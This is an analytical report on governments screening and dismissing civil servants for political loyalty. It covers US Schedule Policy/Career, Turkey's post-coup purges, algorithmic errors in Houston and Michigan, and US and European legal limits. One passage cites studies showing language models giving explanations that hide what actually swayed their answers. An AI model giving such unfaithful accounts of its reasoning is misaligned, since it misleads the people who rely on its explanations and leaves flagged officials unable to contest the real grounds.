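No wave of firings is known to have followed the June order. In August a State Department employee told Government Executive that staff had not yet fully felt its effects. News reports that summer mostly covered plans to move more people.

In June an official said there were no plans to add job titles to the schedule, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. A month later, three people told the news site NOTUS that agencies had been told to find more, and one had heard that "we have to have more!" A senior official quoted in NOTUS's *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will* called the work "an internal planning exercise" and said no decisions had been made.

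A federal worker briefed on the search told NOTUS that OPM and the agencies were using AI to review job descriptions and identify posts to reclassify. The claim has only one unnamed source, but it is quite believable because the exception depends on what a job involves, agencies keep job descriptions as text, and a language model can process thousands of them in an afternoon.

A program that reads job descriptions ranks posts rather than people and has no data on how the holders vote, but its results depend heavily on the criteria. At the State Department, personnel officials used a short questionnaire to reconsider posts at GS-13 and GS-14, one or two grades below the level that dominated the June list. One question was whether the holder creates "draft documents with policy recommendations", which most people who work on foreign policy probably do. One employee said it was unclear how many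 "yes" answers would lead to reclassification. There is no report that software filled in the answers, though it easily could.

The department also told staff to update their job descriptions. If software reads them, their wording matters a great deal. A manager who once exaggerated a job's importance to get it a higher grade may have made its holder easier to fire. Another manager could rewrite a description to get rid of the person in the job.

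Schedule Policy/Career may already be spreading through new vacancies. By 12 August, 137 federal job postings indicated that new hires would or might come under it, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency*. They included jobs for airport security officers, electronics engineers, auditors and staff who answer public requests for records. Some postings may mention the schedule only as a precaution. The White House had promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that line employees, such as Border Patrol agents, would generally be excluded. The Partnership used AI tools to help analyse the postings, and other outsiders can use them to check on the government too, as long as it publishes the postings.

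The government has published little else. Wagner (2026) reports in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that more than 50 Democratic members of Congress asked for details in July because the available documents did not show the order's true scope.

Unions and campaign groups have filed several lawsuits. They argue that the president has stretched the exception beyond its meaning, that employees have a property right in their job protection and cannot lose it without a hearing, and that OPM misrepresented the comments it received. Bednar takes these arguments seriously but expects the Supreme Court to be less receptive than the lower courts. In *NTEU v. Horner*, an appeals court struck down an earlier transfer of posts out of the ordinary civil service because OPM had not backed up its reasons. OPM says it has explained its reasons at length this time.

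### Firing under Article II

Schedule Policy/Career relies on an exception that Congress wrote. The administration also claims that it needs no exception, because Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power and with it the right to remove many career officials, regardless of statute. Presidents had previously used this power only on political appointees, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026).

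The claim depends on dividing federal staff into three classes. A principal officer, such as a cabinet member, exercises significant authority and has no superior but the president. An inferior officer, such as a federal prosecutor, also exercises significant authority but works under a principal officer. Everyone else is an employee. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads.

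In March 2026 the MSPB accepted the administration's argument in the case of two immigration judges fired by the Justice Department, deciding that they were inferior officers whom the attorney general could dismiss at will and that it therefore had to reject their appeals. It added that an agency could not avoid review merely by mentioning Article II (Government Executive, *MSPB relinquishes jurisdiction over some federal worker appeals*, 2026). In June the full bench of a federal appeals court agreed to hear the case, an unusual step.

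On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Bednar (2026) argues in *Slaughter's Silence* that the decision properly applies only to principal officers like her. But the majority wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him" and, unlike some earlier rulings, did not exempt the civil service. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was "extraordinarily broad".

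The next day the Court left in place a ruling that the president may also remove the MSPB's members at will. According to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026), the administration has moved the lawyers who draft the board's decisions into Schedule Policy/Career. An official who appeals to the board now depends on people who could be fired for ruling in his favour.

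Two officials have since won in ordinary federal courts. In February 2025 the administration fired Mary Comans, chief financial officer of the disaster agency FEMA, over payments to house migrants in hotels. NOTUS reported that a press release called her and three colleagues "deep state activists". The government told the MSPB that the board had no power to hear her case, then told the court that she should have gone to the board. The judge rejected this argument in April 2026, and in July he held that *Perkins* still protected her. *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) records that she won on three of her seven counts. According to Law & Crime, she gained a hearing to clear her name but did not get her job back.

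The other is Maurene Comey, a prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years and the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director and an old enemy of Trump. The Justice Department fired her by email in July 2025, citing Article II. Fifteen months later, on 26 October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that the firing violated both the 1978 law and the separation of powers. He awarded her back pay up to December 2025, when she apparently took another job.

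George Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, argues that the two decisions matter to other career staff who received similar letters. He represents fired employees, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported on 4 December that another judge had let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead. All these rulings come from trial courts, and the Supreme Court will probably make the final decision.

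If the Supreme Court overturns *Perkins*, an official's protection from removal may depend on small details of the job. Comans supervised about 450 people and managed a budget of about $45 billion, yet Baker and colleagues thought it a close question whether she was an officer or an employee. The deciding factor for them was a regulation that let her approve certain disaster costs. Two officials of the same rank and title could therefore be classified differently.

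### Political questions for applicants

A president may openly prefer supporters for political posts, and Trump has created more of these posts. Schedule G, which he introduced in July 2025, covers policy jobs whose holders normally leave with the president. Bednar saw it at the time as a step back towards patronage. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* that the administration has already hired people under Schedule G but has not yet written the category into its regulations.

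Schedule C, an older category of political appointee, reached 1,835 people after Trump's first year, while the number of career senior executives fell by 30 percent, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. Political appointees make up a growing share of the workforce's leadership, though they are still a tiny share of the workforce overall.

Some of the screening began before the 2024 election. Project 2025, a plan led by the Heritage Foundation think tank for a conservative presidency, collected details of thousands of possible recruits in a database. Its questionnaire asked whether the president should be able to pursue his agenda "without hindrance from unelected federal officials". In November 2023 Axios reported that AI from the software company Oracle was helping to screen candidates, but did not explain what the software did. Trump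 disowned the project during the campaign, though several of its contributors later joined his administration. It is uncertain how much his staff used the database.

Interviewers asked blunter questions after Trump won the 2024 election. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that they had asked candidates for senior intelligence and law enforcement posts whether the 2020 election was "stolen". The question tests whether candidates will repeat a false claim for the president more than whether they agree with his policies.

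Applicants for ordinary career jobs faced a milder version. In May 2025 OPM introduced four short essay questions for most federal vacancies. One asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and which one or two mattered to them. Applicants had to certify that they had not used AI for their answers. OPM later said that leaving the questions blank would not disqualify anyone. Unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question was an unconstitutional loyalty test for jobs that the law requires to be filled on merit. The administration's best defence is that every civil servant has to carry out lawful policy. That would justify asking applicants whether they are willing to do so, but not asking which of the president's orders they like.

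A government could easily rank such essays by enthusiasm, even without AI. About seven people reading full-time could get through a million 200-word answers in a year. A strong language model could score them all for perhaps $2,000 at 2025 prices. There is no public evidence that any agency has tried. The scores would reveal little about loyalty, because anyone who wants the job can praise an executive order or have a chatbot do it.

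NBC News reported in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used an AI program to find recruits with police experience, who needed less training. The program wrongly picked people whose CVs merely contained the word "officer", including compliance officers. A program that screened for loyalty could make a similar mistake by picking applicants who had only worked on one of the president's policies.

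Private groups have done some of the screening of serving officials. The American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group that received money from Heritage, has published watch lists with the names and photographs of federal employees it considers hostile to Trump's agenda or tied to diversity programmes. Its researchers looked through CVs, social media posts and political donations. Software could extend such a list from dozens of people to every employee with a public profile, but there is no report that the group has used software this way.

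China openly makes political loyalty a condition of joining the civil service. Its civil service law requires officials to support the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system. Applicants who pass the written examination and interview then undergo a political check, in which recruiters look at their files and speak to their schools or employers. For some posts, such as police jobs, recruiters also examine relatives' records. A program could compare the records, much as the discipline inspectors' systems already do, but recruiters would still have to talk to former teachers and colleagues to learn what they think of an applicant.

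## How a dismissed official can challenge algorithmic evidence

A right of appeal is of little use to an official who cannot find out why she lost her job. Suppose a ministry fires a customs inspector because a program gave her a disloyalty score of 87 out of 100, mostly based on an old phone record. To challenge her dismissal, she needs the ministry to tell her about the score. She also needs the phone record, an explanation of how the program used it, and an expert from outside the ministry who can check both for mistakes. Finally, she needs a judge who can reinstate her, and a ruling before she has to leave the profession.

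About 82 percent of the officials Turkey dismissed after 2016 lost their posts through lists attached to decrees, with no warning, chance to reply or individual reasons, according to a legal opinion described in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup dismissals amounted to punishment without due process, legal scholars say* (2026). The government could have used an existing procedure for individual decisions, which officials could have challenged directly in court. The five scholars wrote the opinion for a lawyer who represents one of the dismissed officials, and the Center is an advocacy group founded by exiled Turkish journalists, but anyone can check the published decrees to see whether they gave individual reasons.

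Independent experts did examine some phones, but they seem never to have seen the raw data from ByLock's server.

### The appeals commission

In 2017 the government created a commission to hear appeals against the decrees. Other courts then sent people there, and the Constitutional Court of Türkiye turned away 72,134 cases because the applicants had not yet tried the commission.

In February 2017, Turkey's prime minister promised that the Inquiry Commission on the State of Emergency Measures would start within weeks. It took its first applications in July, according to a motion published by the Grand National Assembly of Turkey. It issued its first decisions in December, seventeen months after the coup attempt. The government had planned for the commission to last two years but kept extending its term, and it closed in January 2023.

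By then, Daily Sabah reported, the commission had approved 17,960 applications, or 14 percent, and rejected 109,332. People who waited longest were more likely to succeed. The commission approved 13 percent of the applications it decided up to October 2021, but 33 percent of the last 8,900 or so. Some applicants in this last group had probably been waiting for a criminal court to acquit them.

The commission had 205 staff, so each case received about two days of one person's time on average. It held no hearings, and the government appointed five of its seven members. It used a data analysis system and judged applicants on 116 criteria similar to those in the criminal investigations. An appeals body that applies much the same criteria as the original screeners can catch a wrong name, but it is unlikely to notice a bad criterion. The commission was fairer about family links than the navy's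 scoring card, approving 1,956 applications from people whose spouses it had rejected.

More than half of the appeals the commission rejected came from people whom criminal courts had sentenced to prison. Many of those courts had relied on ByLock evidence, so a faulty conviction could also lead the commission to reject someone's appeal against dismissal. Anyone whose appeal was rejected had 60 days to sue in designated administrative courts in Ankara, according to Turkish Minute.

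### Two rulings on criminal convictions

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, the teacher from Kayseri, challenged his criminal conviction at the European Court of Human Rights. In September 2016 the police had sent prosecutors a report on 147 dismissed teachers that named him as a ByLock user without explaining how they had identified him. The police arrested him the next day. The intelligence service did not give prosecutors the raw server data until December.

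In Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a dismissed teacher who had been convicted of membership of an armed terrorist organisation, mainly for using the messaging app ByLock. Under Turkish law this is a crime of intent, so prosecutors must prove that the accused knew what the organisation was and chose to belong to it. Turkish judges had inferred both knowledge and intent from use of the app, which made guilt virtually automatic. The Court held by eleven votes to six that this was punishment without law, which the European Convention on Human Rights forbids even in an emergency.

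The Court also found the trial unfair because the Turkish courts had not explained why Yalçınkaya could not have the data or addressed his doubts about its reliability. Judges have to examine evidence especially closely if a defendant cannot test it himself, though the Court did not give every defendant a right to raw data. It added that digital evidence calls for neither stricter nor looser safeguards than other evidence, so the same reasoning should apply to a score from a language model.

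In May 2026 the Court extended its reasoning on intent to *Yasak v. Türkiye*, a case that did not involve ByLock. Şaban Yasak had supervised students in a Gülen-linked education network until 2014, and a Turkish court sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. The evidence included former members' testimony that he used a code name, his employment records, a 2,000-lira bank deposit and phone calls to other suspects. The government conceded that the acts it attributed to him had all been legal at the time, but argued that he could have anticipated the movement's secret cells in the army. The majority replied that prosecutors had to prove what he actually knew and intended.

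Seven of the seventeen judges dissented because they thought the majority was reweighing the evidence, which is a job for national courts (Yeşil 2026, *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*). The objection has some force, and a smaller panel had unanimously found no violation in 2024. But the majority's view matters for systems like the FETÖ-Meter, which mostly add up lawful acts, because a high total cannot show what a person intended.

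### Rulings on dismissals

Neither ruling gives anyone their job back, because a state may dismiss an official it could not convict. In three cases announced in March 2026, Turkey's Constitutional Court held that an acquittal does not stop the authorities from finding that an official had links to the Gülen movement. The court's *Press Release concerning the Judgments on the Applicants’ Dismissal from Public Office* (2026) explains that such a finding must still rest on serious, objective and concrete facts. The court ruled for a man known as B.K. because his visits to an alleged member's home and his friendships with three suspended colleagues might have been innocent. It ruled against two people whom witnesses had seen organising the movement's meetings. The test is sensible, and an official dismissed for good exam marks and a Bank Asya account ought to win easily under it.

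In January 2026, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a dismissal involving digital evidence that the employee had not seen. İ.Ç., a history lecturer in Ankara, lost his job in August 2016, and his university at first told him only that it had dismissed him under an emergency decree. When he sued, the university revealed that the Council of Higher Education had written to say his name was on a list of ByLock users. In March 2017, he asked the judges to order the authorities to produce the information behind this claim. The judges refused without explanation and upheld his dismissal, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer’s fair trial rights*.

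The European Court found the trial unfair because the university could rely on an allegation that İ.Ç. had no real chance to challenge. Turkey cited the state of emergency, but the Court answered that the decrees had not clearly removed judges' power to review dismissals. The ruling came more than nine years after İ.Ç. lost his job.

The Court has not yet decided whether the decree lists themselves were lawful. In June 2026 it put questions to Turkey in *Candar and Others*, a case brought by 23 dismissed officials. Its questions covered issues including the lifetime ban on returning to public service. Turkish Minute (2025) reported that the Court had received a "substantial number" of dismissal applications since October 2025 and was introducing special rules to handle them.

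### How far Turkey has complied

Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called the Yalçınkaya ruling unacceptable and said the Court had overstepped its jurisdiction, according to Euronews (2023). A Turkish court then upheld Yalçınkaya's conviction at his retrial (The Arrested Lawyers Initiative and The Italian Federation for Human Rights, *NGO Communication under Rule 9(2)*, 2025).

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of European governments, checks whether states carry out the Court's judgments. In *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (Application No. 15669/20)* (2025), it welcomed examples of Turkish judges, particularly in the highest court of appeal, examining intent properly, and asked for evidence that the lower courts were doing the same.

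The Court found the same violations in 893 more applications on one day in June 2026, bringing the total to 3,554 applicants by one lawyer's count, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. The Court awarded these applicants no damages and left them to seek retrials. Turkey has convicted more than 126,000 people over alleged links to the movement.

Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of the 1,598 retrial requests made by people who won in four 2025 judgments, according to government figures in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). Only 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal by October 2026, and the rest were still in progress, so it is too early to say how many convictions will stand. These are criminal cases, and an acquittal would not automatically restore anyone's job.

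### Secret scores in Houston and false fraud findings in Michigan

An American case that had nothing to do with political loyalty shows how much depends on whether people can check a program's results. The Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their pupils' test results with the results the software predicted. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers the software rated ineffective. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

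The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let its claim of unfair procedure go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could lead to a teacher's dismissal. Correcting one score could also change other teachers' scores, which gave the district a reason not to correct any. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that the company could keep it secret, but that a public employer should stop using scores it cannot explain for such decisions. The district settled that year, agreeing not to end contracts over scores that teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

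The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use at all. The teachers won because they could not check the scores, and they did not have to prove that the scores were wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. When records did not match, the program sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account he no longer used. If he did not answer within ten days, the program could find him guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

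The state later reviewed the findings up to August 2015:

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Staff involvement probably helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Nearly half of the findings that employees helped make were still wrong. The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. Claimants brought a class action that year, but the state fought it up to Michigan's Supreme Court and didn't settle until 2022, for $20 million. By then, some people had gone bankrupt.

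### Security clearances

The Houston teachers could sue because they had a legal right to their jobs. American officials who need a security clearance are in a weaker position, even if they have ordinary tenure. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job in the 1980s after the Navy denied him a clearance over old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not examine whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance. The board could check only whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one and followed the required steps, and whether the Navy could have moved him to another post.

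The Court argued that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, which outsiders are badly placed to judge. This is reasonable when the evidence comes from a spy whose name has to stay secret, but much less convincing if the real objection is to the official's politics. In a 2013 case involving two employees, one of them an accounting technician, a federal appeals court extended the rule to posts that an agency calls "sensitive", even if the holder sees no secrets.

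An official whose security clearance is revoked usually gets a written explanation and an appeal inside the agency, but only as far as national security allows. Lower courts disagree about whether the official can still bring a constitutional claim. The government already checks clearance holders continuously with automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. If it added a loyalty score and revoked clearances because of it, the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether the score was right.

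### Whether AI shields a purge

Secrecy can protect a purge from challenge whether or not a computer is involved. AI could add to that protection in other ways, most simply by flagging more people than an appeals body can quickly hear. Turkey's commission decided about 25,000 cases a year. At that rate, it would need more than eight years to hear appeals from the 216,000 people flagged in the earlier example of a hypothetical loyalty test.

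Judges may also trust a computer too much. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in most cases after an accounting system called Horizon wrongly showed money missing. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defence had evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier held the records of Horizon's faults.

A newer problem is that language models can write convincing reasons for a decision already made. At 2025 prices, a strong model could have written a personal letter to each of the 50,875 people in Turkey's decree of 1 September 2016 for roughly $1,300 in total, assuming each person had a file of about 4,000 words. Those letters would satisfy a court that asks only whether the official received individual reasons.

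A model's explanation of why it flagged an official may leave out what actually influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with arguments about the question. Of 426 such explanations that the researchers read, one mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These were test questions and older models, but a model influenced by an official's donation to the opposition could similarly write that she had missed deadlines.

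A manager and a screening program can both supply a pretext for dismissal, but the program is easier to test. If the ministry has kept the program, its settings and the data, an expert can run a dismissed customs inspector's file again without her phone record. If her score drops from 87 to 40, the record affected the score, even if her dismissal letter gave another reason. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the expert would have to repeat the test, but repeating it costs little.

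A program also tends to make the same mistake about many people, so proving a fault in one case can help all of them. The discovery of the prayer app's hidden code cleared thousands of Turks at once, whereas false reports from a thousand informants would have to be rebutted one by one. In Britain, 555 people who had run post offices won a group lawsuit in 2019 after forcing the Post Office to disclose a log of Horizon's known errors, though legal costs took most of the money.

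AI evidence could be easier to challenge than an informant's word if the law requires agencies to keep the AI program's records and hand them over. But an official can't ask for these records unless she knows a program was used, and agencies don't have to mention one in a dismissal letter under Schedule Policy/Career.

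## Legal limits on political profiling of public employees

American and European law both forbid governments to punish most public employees for their politics. European law also restricts the earlier step of collecting and scoring people's opinions. American law has little comparable beyond one clause of the Privacy Act of 1974. Both systems make exceptions for certain jobs and for security work.

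### Party membership under the US Constitution

In 1970 a new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, dismissed Republican staff who could not get a Democratic sponsor. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) the Supreme Court held that such firings violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech and association, but it exempted policymaking jobs. *Branti v. Finkel* (1980) replaced that exemption with a stricter test, requiring the employer to show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well. A governor's speechwriter may need to share the governor's party. The Court observed that party has no bearing on how well a state university's football coach does the job, even though the coach makes policy.

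In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to hiring, promotion, transfers and recalls after layoffs. Illinois's Republican governor had frozen state hiring, and his office decided on exceptions. The plaintiffs said the office considered whether people had voted in Republican primaries or given the party money. One plaintiff, a road equipment operator named Franklin Taylor, said he could not transfer closer to home because local Republican chairmen opposed it.

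The vote was five to four, as Allred (1990) notes in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political Patronage Practices*. The majority thought a government could secure a loyal, productive workforce by less restrictive means, such as choosing certain senior officials for their political views, according to Johnson and Libecap's *Courts, a Protected Bureaucracy, and Reinventing Government*. The dissenters replied that patronage was as old as the republic and helped keep the parties strong.

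The sheriff's staff in *Elrod* had no tenure, so the rule against firing public employees for their party affiliation protects at-will employees too. Moving a purchasing manager into Schedule Policy/Career therefore does not settle whether the president may fire him for being a Democrat. A court would still have to decide whether party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for his job, unless the Supreme Court's broader view of presidential removal power eventually displaces the rule.

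### What employees say

Courts apply a different test when the employer objects to an employee's words. Since *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they have weighed the employee's interest in speaking as a citizen about public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed protection from anything employees say as part of their official duties. An economist's blog post about tariffs may therefore be protected even though her memo to the minister is not.

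The test can protect shocking remarks. In 1981 a clerk in a Texas constable's office heard that someone had shot President Reagan and told a colleague she hoped the next attempt would succeed. The Supreme Court ruled for her five to four, partly because her job was clerical and her remark had not disrupted the office. Many of the disputes over the Kirk posts depended on the same balance.

Two other rulings are relevant to software errors. In *Waters v. Churchill* (1994), the leading opinion allowed an employer to act on what it reasonably believes an employee said, but only after a reasonable effort to find out what was said. A manager who relied on a software score without reading the employee's posts would have trouble meeting that standard. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a New Jersey detective picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him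 because they thought he was supporting the mayor's opponent. The Court let him sue although he had taken no part in the campaign, because it judged the demotion by the employer's motive. An employee whom a program wrongly labels as an opponent could use the same argument.

State and local employees can sue for damages over political discrimination. Civil service law also forbids such discrimination against federal employees, but they mostly have to complain to the Office of Special Counsel or, in Schedule Policy/Career posts, to their own agency.

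### Files on people's opinions

The Privacy Act prohibits federal agencies from keeping records of how anyone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees to it, or it is relevant to authorised law enforcement. Agencies can exempt CIA and criminal law enforcement files from much of the act but not from this prohibition, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974, 2004 Edition* (2004).

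The law enforcement exception is the clause's main weakness, because the act never defines "law enforcement." In *Bassiouni v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2006), an appeals court consulted the act's legislative history and let the FBI keep its file on a law professor. Appeals courts also disagree about whether an agency must delete such a record once it is no longer relevant to an investigation.

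The clause has worked against political screening at least once. Under President George W. Bush, Justice Department officials looked up job applicants online and annotated their application forms with what they found. The resulting case, *Gerlich v. Department of Justice*, cost the government more than $500,000 in damages and legal fees, according to Salem Press. The department had destroyed the annotated forms, and an appeals court decided that this could count against it. Deleting a screening program's output might count against an agency in the same way.

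To win damages, an employee has to show that the record harmed her and that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the Privacy Act compensates financial loss but not distress. An employee who discovers that her agency has scored her politics, but who has kept her job and salary, may therefore only be able to get the record deleted.

### European data protection

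The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars employers from processing data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies. Consent is rarely a valid exception at work, because staff cannot freely refuse their employer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian ethics declaration that could reveal an official's sexual orientation by naming his partner. By the same reasoning, a score for hostility to the government would very probably count as data about political opinions.

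An exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that this applies only if the person clearly chose to make the information available to everyone. Even then, an employer needs a legal basis for using the data and must normally tell the people concerned.

The GDPR also gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A ministry therefore could not avoid the rule by having a manager sign whatever the program recommends.

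These rules do not cover national security, which EU law leaves to member states. The Court has read that exclusion narrowly too. An intelligence service checking its own staff may therefore fall outside the GDPR, but a transport ministry cannot avoid the GDPR just by calling its staff a security risk. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to both.

### What the AI Act bans now

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, which regulates particular uses of AI. The amendment postponed the duties for AI systems used in employment by 16 months, the National Law Review reported. It withdrew nothing already in force and added two new bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

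| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on some kinds of social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for AI used in hiring, promotion, dismissal or monitoring of staff | 2 December 2027 |

The Chinese device that supposedly measured gratitude to the party from faces and brain waves would very likely be illegal in a European workplace. Software that analyses posts is harder to classify, because text is not biometric data. It might fall under the social scoring ban, which forbids classifying people over time by their behaviour or predicted traits if this leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. No court seems to have decided whether the ban covers loyalty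 scores for officials.

When the employment duties take effect, public employers will have to tell staff about such systems, assign competent people to oversee them and keep logs. The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry could screen officers without following it.

### Loyalty to a constitution

Germany has gone further than most democracies in demanding political loyalty from officials. Many judges and civil servants of the Weimar Republic despised the democracy they served, and some helped to destroy it. In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the state premiers agreed to keep people hostile to the democratic constitution out of public service. The agreement became known as the decree on radicals. Authorities then routinely asked the domestic intelligence service about applicants.

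A common estimate is that West German authorities checked the political loyalty of 3.5 million people, rejected about 1,250 applicants and dismissed about 265 officials. Another count puts the checks at 1.4 million and the people rejected or dismissed at about 1,100. On either count, fewer than one check in a thousand led to a rejection or dismissal, though the figures omit people who never applied because they expected to be refused. The checks became less common from 1979, and Bavaria was the last state to end them, in 1991.

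Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and belonged to the German Communist Party, which was legal. The state suspended her in 1986 and then dismissed her, although nobody accused her of indoctrinating pupils. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Germany could require officials to be loyal to its constitution. It still ruled for her, by ten votes to nine, because Germany had demanded the same absolute loyalty of every official regardless of rank or duties, and because dismissal left a teacher with almost no chance of similar work. In a later ruling on Ukraine's lustration law, the Court also faulted the authorities for ignoring what individuals had done.

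The International Labour Organization's 1958 convention on discrimination at work forbids discrimination over political opinion but allows requirements inherent in a particular job. It also permits measures against people justifiably suspected of activities that endanger the state, provided they can appeal. In 1987 an ILO inquiry concluded that West Germany's practice went beyond these exceptions in several respects, which the government disputed. The United States has not ratified the convention. It has ratified the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which guarantees equal access to public service, but individuals generally cannot enforce that treaty in American courts.

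Governments have good reason to demand loyalty to a constitution. A judge who wants to abolish elections may help someone do it, and voters cannot easily remove her. But loyalty to a constitution can conflict with loyalty to a leader. Clara, the tax official in the earlier example who refuses an unlawful order to audit the leader's critics, would pass a test of constitutional loyalty but fail a test of personal loyalty. In August 1934 the Nazi government replaced officials' oath to the constitution with an oath of obedience to Adolf Hitler, under which a refusal like Clara's would have been a breach of duty.

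The distinction is easy to abuse, since a government can call its opponents enemies of the constitution. *Vogt* gives a judge some protection against this by requiring the employer to point to the person's job and conduct, and a score computed from opinions shows neither.

### A ministry that scores its staff

Suppose a transport ministry uses a language model to score each of its 5,000 staff for hostility to the government, based on their public posts. It then transfers the 200 highest scorers to remote offices. One of the people transferred is Ellen, a bridge engineer who wrote that the minister had "wrecked the railways".

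An American court would ask whether the ministry moved her because of her party. If it did, *Rutan* would apply, and the ministry could not plausibly argue that bridge engineers must support the president. The ministry would more likely say that it objected to what she wrote. The railways are a matter of public concern and she was not writing as part of her job, so a high hostility score would not be enough. The ministry would need evidence that her post had harmed its work, or that it would have moved her anyway.

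Getting these questions before a judge would be harder than answering them. A federal employee normally cannot appeal a transfer that leaves her grade and pay unchanged, so Ellen would have to start with the Special Counsel. Her Privacy Act claim looks stronger, because the ministry has kept a record of her political speech with no obvious exception to rely on, and she can claim any moving costs it refused to pay.

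EU law would restrict the ministry's screening even before it transferred anyone. The ministry would have to identify a law that allowed it to infer its engineers' political opinions, and show that the screening was necessary and proportionate. Ellen's public post would not count as her publishing the inference about her loyalty. The ministry would also have to show that it had assessed the risks, told its staff, and had someone genuinely reconsider each case. A data protection authority could order it to stop and delete the scores, though some countries exempt public bodies from fines. But a ministry willing to break the ban on political profiling might well fail to tell its staff, so Ellen might never know to complain.

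### Suppliers' terms of use

AI companies also set limits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids customers to track a person's online activity or communications without consent, even by analysing data they already hold. Ellen's ministry would break this rule. The policy also bans rating people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent", which seems to permit scoring people who have only been notified. It mentions inferring political opinions only in connection with biometric data. If a customer uses the model to recommend disciplining or dismissing someone, a qualified person must review the recommendation and the employee must be told that AI was involved.

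The company can agree to different terms with governments. An earlier support page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the company might allow, but kept the ban on domestic surveillance.

That ban has led to a dispute with the federal government. Gizmodo relayed a report that the ban had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency. The Pentagon later sought to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Trump banned the company's products across the government.

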